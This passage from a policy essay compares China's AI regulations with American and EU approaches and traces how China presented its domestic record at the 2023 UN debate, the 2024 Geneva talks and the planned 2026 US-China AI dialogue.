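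The five Chinese documents together covered 23 of the 45 categories, and the generative AI measures alone covered 20. The European Union's policies also covered 23, but the AI Act set mandatory requirements for only seven of those. All three governments addressed discrimination, privacy violations and automated decision-making, but only China had a category for disrupting social order.

The count for the measures is probably a little high, because the researchers illustrate a risk in "the law itself" with a passage on medical advice, counseling and automatic control that matches TC260's document, not the measures. They also undercount in one place, finding risks to workers' rights only in the American executive order of October 2023, although China's recommendation rules, which they included, protect the pay and rest of platform workers. A larger problem is that counting categories measures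 breadth rather than priority, so one clause against age discrimination counts as much as a whole system of content review.

The rules' legal force is a stronger argument for the opposing view. Chinese companies had to comply, whereas the American order asked mostly for voluntary action, and the researchers thought the generative AI measures were perhaps the most impactful AI regulation then in effect. But *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) points out that state laws in the United States supply many binding rules for particular uses. The American order also placed a few mandatory duties on companies that trained the very largest models, until the next administration revoked it in January 2025. Those duties depended on the computing power used in training, not on whether the public could use the product. On frontier risks, then, the American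 approach was less binding but covered a stage of development that China's measures left out.

The rules protect people from discrimination, privacy violations, fraud and overwork, and a government interested only in censorship would not have needed most of those clauses. But the rules fall short on enforcement, since the most detailed testing concerns political content and discrimination, and the clause on workers carries no fine.

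### From 2024 to late 2026

China's official account of AI risk broadened after Geneva. In September 2024 TC260 published the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding guide. Its section on content covers familiar risks, and Zou and Zhang quote a passage on false information, discrimination, privacy leaks and threats to "ideological security". But the framework also covers the misuse of AI for weapons and the possibility that future systems will replicate themselves and try to take control from humans. A revision in September 2025 made preventing a loss of control one of its guiding principles.

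The binding rules stayed closer to the older concerns. Labeling rules that took effect on 1 September 2025, with a mandatory technical standard, require both visible and hidden labels, as the deep synthesis rules do. That December, according to the legal guide publisher Chambers, the CAC published draft rules for services, such as AI companions, that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. The draft suggests that regulators were again interested in users' dependence on chatbots, two years after they removed the generative AI measures' protection for adults.

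China now also addresses AI in higher-level law. According to China Services Info's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law highlighting safe AI development*, the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 to strengthen risk monitoring and the regulation of AI safety. The country's new five-year plan calls for "trigger-based regulation", which a contributor to DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* explains as letting innovation go ahead and stepping in quickly when concrete risks emerge. China dealt with news apps and face-swapping in roughly this way, but the approach is less reassuring for a harm that could be catastrophic the first time it happens.

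China has still not passed the general AI law that the State Council announced in 2023. In March 2026 the legislature promised only more research on the subject, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026). By May the State Council wanted to speed up comprehensive legislation, MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reported, and Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported the same aim in early November. On 6 November lawmakers ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. The new laws they adopted that day covered cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), but not AI.

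## How China used its domestic record before and at Geneva

On 18 July 2023, five days after regulators published the generative AI measures, the United Nations Security Council held its first debate on AI. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the council that his country had continually improved its laws, ethical norms, safety monitoring and evaluation for AI (*2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, 2023). His examples included a 2017 national AI plan and two position papers China had submitted to the UN. He did not mention the new measures or either of the earlier rules. The omission may mean little, since the measures were not yet in force and the debate was about international peace.

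Another speaker, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, was encouraged that many countries were emphasizing safety testing and cited "China's recently announced generative AI rules" as an example, according to the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023). This description was generous, since the security assessment mostly concerns content. Zhang, who spoke later, thanked Clark for the briefing but did not respond to this point.

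Zhang spent more time on principles. He said that humans must always be able to "press the stop button at critical moments" and that countries should be free to build AI governance systems that suit their own conditions and culture. He also accused "a certain developed country", clearly the United States, of forming exclusive clubs and obstructing other countries' technological development.

### The Global AI Governance Initiative

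Three months later, on 18 October 2023, Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short, non-binding statement of principles. The text, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), cites none of the three rules, but several of its clauses resemble them.

| Subject | China's position in the Initiative | Nearest provision in the three rules |
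|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | Opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries | Bans on rigging trending lists (recommendation rules, Article 14) and on fake news (deep synthesis rules, Article 6) |
| Traceability | People should be able to review, monitor and trace AI | Technical marks and logs (deep synthesis rules, Article 16); explanations to inspectors (generative AI measures, Article 19) |
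| Data accuracy | Developers should make data more authentic and accurate | "Effective measures" to improve training data (generative AI measures, Article 7) |
| Tiered management | Test AI by level of risk and manage it by tier and category | Grading of algorithms by their influence on opinion, number of users and other factors (recommendation rules, Article 23) |
| Discrimination | Avoid bias by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender | Steps against discrimination in data and services (generative AI measures, Article 4) |
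| Human control | AI should always remain under human control | None |
| International institution | Supports UN discussions on setting one up to govern AI | None |
| Technology barriers | Opposes exclusive groups, monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" | None |
| Developing countries | Should have a greater say and receive assistance | None |

The clause on discrimination is one of the closest matches, because Article 4 of the measures lists the same four characteristics in the same order, along with others. This does not prove that the Initiative's wording was copied from the measures, since such phrases are common in Chinese policy documents and some are also common in other countries' documents.

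Some clauses in the Initiative resemble the domestic rules but have a different purpose. The domestic bans on disinformation control what people in China see, while the Initiative's clause is about one country using AI against another. China also opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' "social systems and social order", a phrase broad enough that a government might invoke it against a foreign chatbot that criticized its political system. The Initiative calls for tiered management but leaves "risk" undefined, whereas Article 23 of the recommendation rules lists influence on public opinion first among its criteria. A foreign official could therefore easily agree to manage AI by level of risk while having different risks in mind.

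The promise of human control is the part of the Initiative closest to Western worries about frontier risks, but it has the least support in the three rules. The rules require manual intervention only in what a platform shows its users. The nearest domestic source for the promise is the non-binding ethical norms of September 2021.

The parts of the Initiative that China stressed most clearly in its public account of the Geneva talks were support for a UN institution and opposition to technology barriers. Both are matters of foreign policy, so it is unsurprising that rules for Chinese companies do not cover them.

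### Two accounts of one meeting

A phrase in China's readout is the closest thing to public evidence that it described its rules at Geneva. In Geopolitechs's translation, both sides presented their views on AI's risks, along with governance measures and steps to make AI useful to the economy. The official English version, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), says the two sides shared "views" on governance measures, which could also mean they discussed regulation in general. The White House wrote that the two countries discussed their "respective approaches to AI safety and risk management". Neither government named any of the three rules.

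According to the Chinese readout of the Geneva talks, China wanted AI to be "beneficial, safe and fair", supported the UN as the main channel for governing it, and was ready to work with other countries, including the United States, on a global framework and standards. China also protested against American "restrictions and repression" in AI.

In its statement, the White House called for "global consensus" on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and said it had raised concerns about "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). The Chinese readout leaves out this complaint. There is no mention of the UN or the protest in the American statement.

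The two sides also seem to have wanted different discussions. American officials had asked for an emphasis on advanced systems, but the Chinese readout refers only to the risks of AI in general. China had binding rules to describe on the general subject, but much less on advanced systems. The Americans approached the meeting as competitors. One official told reporters beforehand, according to Nextgov, "We are in a competition to shape the rules of the road", but added that the two sides might also find some rules that every country could accept.

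### Regulation or relations with Washington

After the talks, Geopolitechs published a commentary by a participant in several expert discussions on AI governance in China and abroad. He reported that some Chinese experts believed China had already overtaken the United States in regulating AI. Chinese companies had to watermark AI-generated content, train on lawful data and evaluate the safety of their models. The United States had no comparable act of Congress and relied on voluntary commitments and an executive order that the next president might not keep.

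These experts were largely right about the law, but the commentary exaggerates in calling the duties "long-standing", since the oldest had been in force for only 16 months when the delegations met. The experts' doubts about the American order proved justified after the change of administration.

The American experts at these discussions instead wanted to know whether China took seriously the danger that advanced models could help people make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and whether it would adopt the same standards as the United States. China's requirements for watermarks and lawful training data do not address those concerns.

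The head of the Foreign Ministry's North America department led the Chinese delegation at Geneva, even though the ministry's arms control department handles international negotiations on AI governance. Geopolitechs infers from this that Beijing saw the talks mainly as part of its relations with Washington, much like talks on climate change, and that AI safety came second. The Carnegie Endowment put it more bluntly in May 2026, saying that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted.

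The protest in the Chinese readout supports this view. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, says the protest "clearly refers" to American export controls. Washington had revised its rules on chip exports several times in the previous 18 months. But Carnegie's contrast is probably too simple, because four of the six Chinese bodies at the talks were domestic ministries or regulators. They included the CAC, which Beijing would hardly have needed there if it only wanted to complain about chips.

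The two explanations are compatible. If China wanted the controls eased, it had a reason to show that it managed AI responsibly, and its domestic rules were its most concrete evidence. There is no public record of Chinese officials citing the rules at Geneva as a reason to ease the controls. That argument was unlikely to succeed because the Americans had already ruled out bargaining over technology controls.

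### Whose governance is responsible?

The White House did not explain what it meant by "misuse". Geopolitechs suggested that the word probably referred to surveillance, disinformation and human rights, issues American officials often raise with China. Keaten and Chan pointed out that China has one of the world's most intrusive digital surveillance systems, part of which uses AI.

The complaint implies an objection to China's use of its domestic record, though American officials did not make it explicit in their public statement. Some of the rules exist to keep content in line with the party's values, and strictly enforcing censorship does not show that a government is responsible. The rules also bind companies and do little to limit the state's own use of AI. For example, the consent rule for face-swapping tools does not restrict police use of facial recognition.

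This objection is strong against the rules on political content but much weaker against those on deepfakes, discrimination or delivery riders' pay, which would be reasonable in any country. Some American lawmakers feared that China might back political deepfakes, but Keaten and Chan noted that China, unlike the United States, had passed national rules against manipulative fakes. The lawmakers' fear could still be justified, because a domestic ban on companies and users does not prevent a state from spreading fakes abroad.

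China replies that systems of governance may legitimately differ. Zhang made this argument at the Security Council in 2023, and the Initiative calls for "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". Zhang's successor, Fu Cong, repeated it at another Security Council meeting on AI in December 2024, when he opposed letting a few countries write rules and impose them on others.

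Fu also seems to have made the most explicit use of the domestic record. He reportedly told the council that in 2023 China had issued "the world's first legislative document on generative AI". The phrase comes from a reporter's summary in China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide*, so these may not be his exact words. He almost certainly meant the generative AI measures, which are not a law in the strict sense. He spoke seven months after Geneva, so his remark is not evidence of what the Chinese delegation said there.

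China argues both that each country should govern AI according to its own conditions and that other countries should recognize its achievement in regulating first. These arguments are hard to reconcile. If countries should regulate according to their own conditions, being first is little evidence that China regulates well. And if China wants recognition for being first, other countries are entitled to examine what its rules require and whom they protect. China can fairly cite national differences to reject having to copy American rules, but this gives outsiders no way to check whether its own rules are working.

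### The dialogue of 2026

RSIS warned after Geneva that a second Trump administration might suspend the AI talks, and no second round followed for two years. In May 2026, Xi and President Donald Trump met in Beijing and agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman confirmed the agreement, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*.

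The United States was no closer to accepting Chinese regulation as a model. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the planned guardrails and "roll those out to the world". He doubted there would be any talks if China were ahead in AI. Fu had objected to something similar at the UN.

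Quartz (2026) reported in July that Bessent would lead the American team and that China had yet to decide which ministries would take part. On 20 September, economic officials from both countries discussed a channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). The two governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel at the end of Xi's state visit that week. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that China called the forum an "AI Dialogue" and the White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and had proposed "super intelligence" as a replacement, so the American name does not necessarily limit the talks to the most advanced models.

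A reporter asked the Foreign Ministry on 8 October when the first meeting of the dialogue would take place, and the ministry referred the question to the "competent authorities", according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026). The answer suggests that the ministry, which had been in charge at Geneva, no longer was.

That autumn, Yuyuan Tantian, an account run by China's state broadcaster, published a commentary on what the two sides might discuss, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It proposed shared standards for classifying and grading AI risks, starting with what counts as a "major risk" and which kinds of model behavior amount to a serious loss of control. It also called for binding terms for reporting incidents, including deadlines, and a greater say for other countries. China's recommendation rules had used grading mainly to deal with public opinion, and the commentary applied the same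 idea to models that escape human control, although it also mentioned deepfakes and social trust.

Bessent described the American aims in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two countries to compare how they review advanced models before deployment and how they keep people responsible for oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). China could describe its security assessment, but that would add little to a comparison focused on weapons or loss of control.

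China's public summary of the planned dialogue did not mention pre-release checks, EconoTimes reported a week later in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The governments had also not said publicly who would staff the incident channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after a warning. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

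Meanwhile, China's own commerce and science ministries had proposed restricting exports of 23 AI-related technologies, partly to stop AI from escaping control or spreading improperly. They said normal international exchanges could continue, but the proposal makes it harder for China to argue that other countries' technology barriers are illegitimate in principle.

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation. New American restrictions on AI chips were already straining relations again, according to CNA's *Warm embrace,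 fragile truce* (2026).

Five days later the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. His article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), appeared in the Chinese business publication Caixin, which still described the next round as due in November. By 5 December there was no known public report that the round had taken place, and no published result. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit, according to *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026), from the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations.
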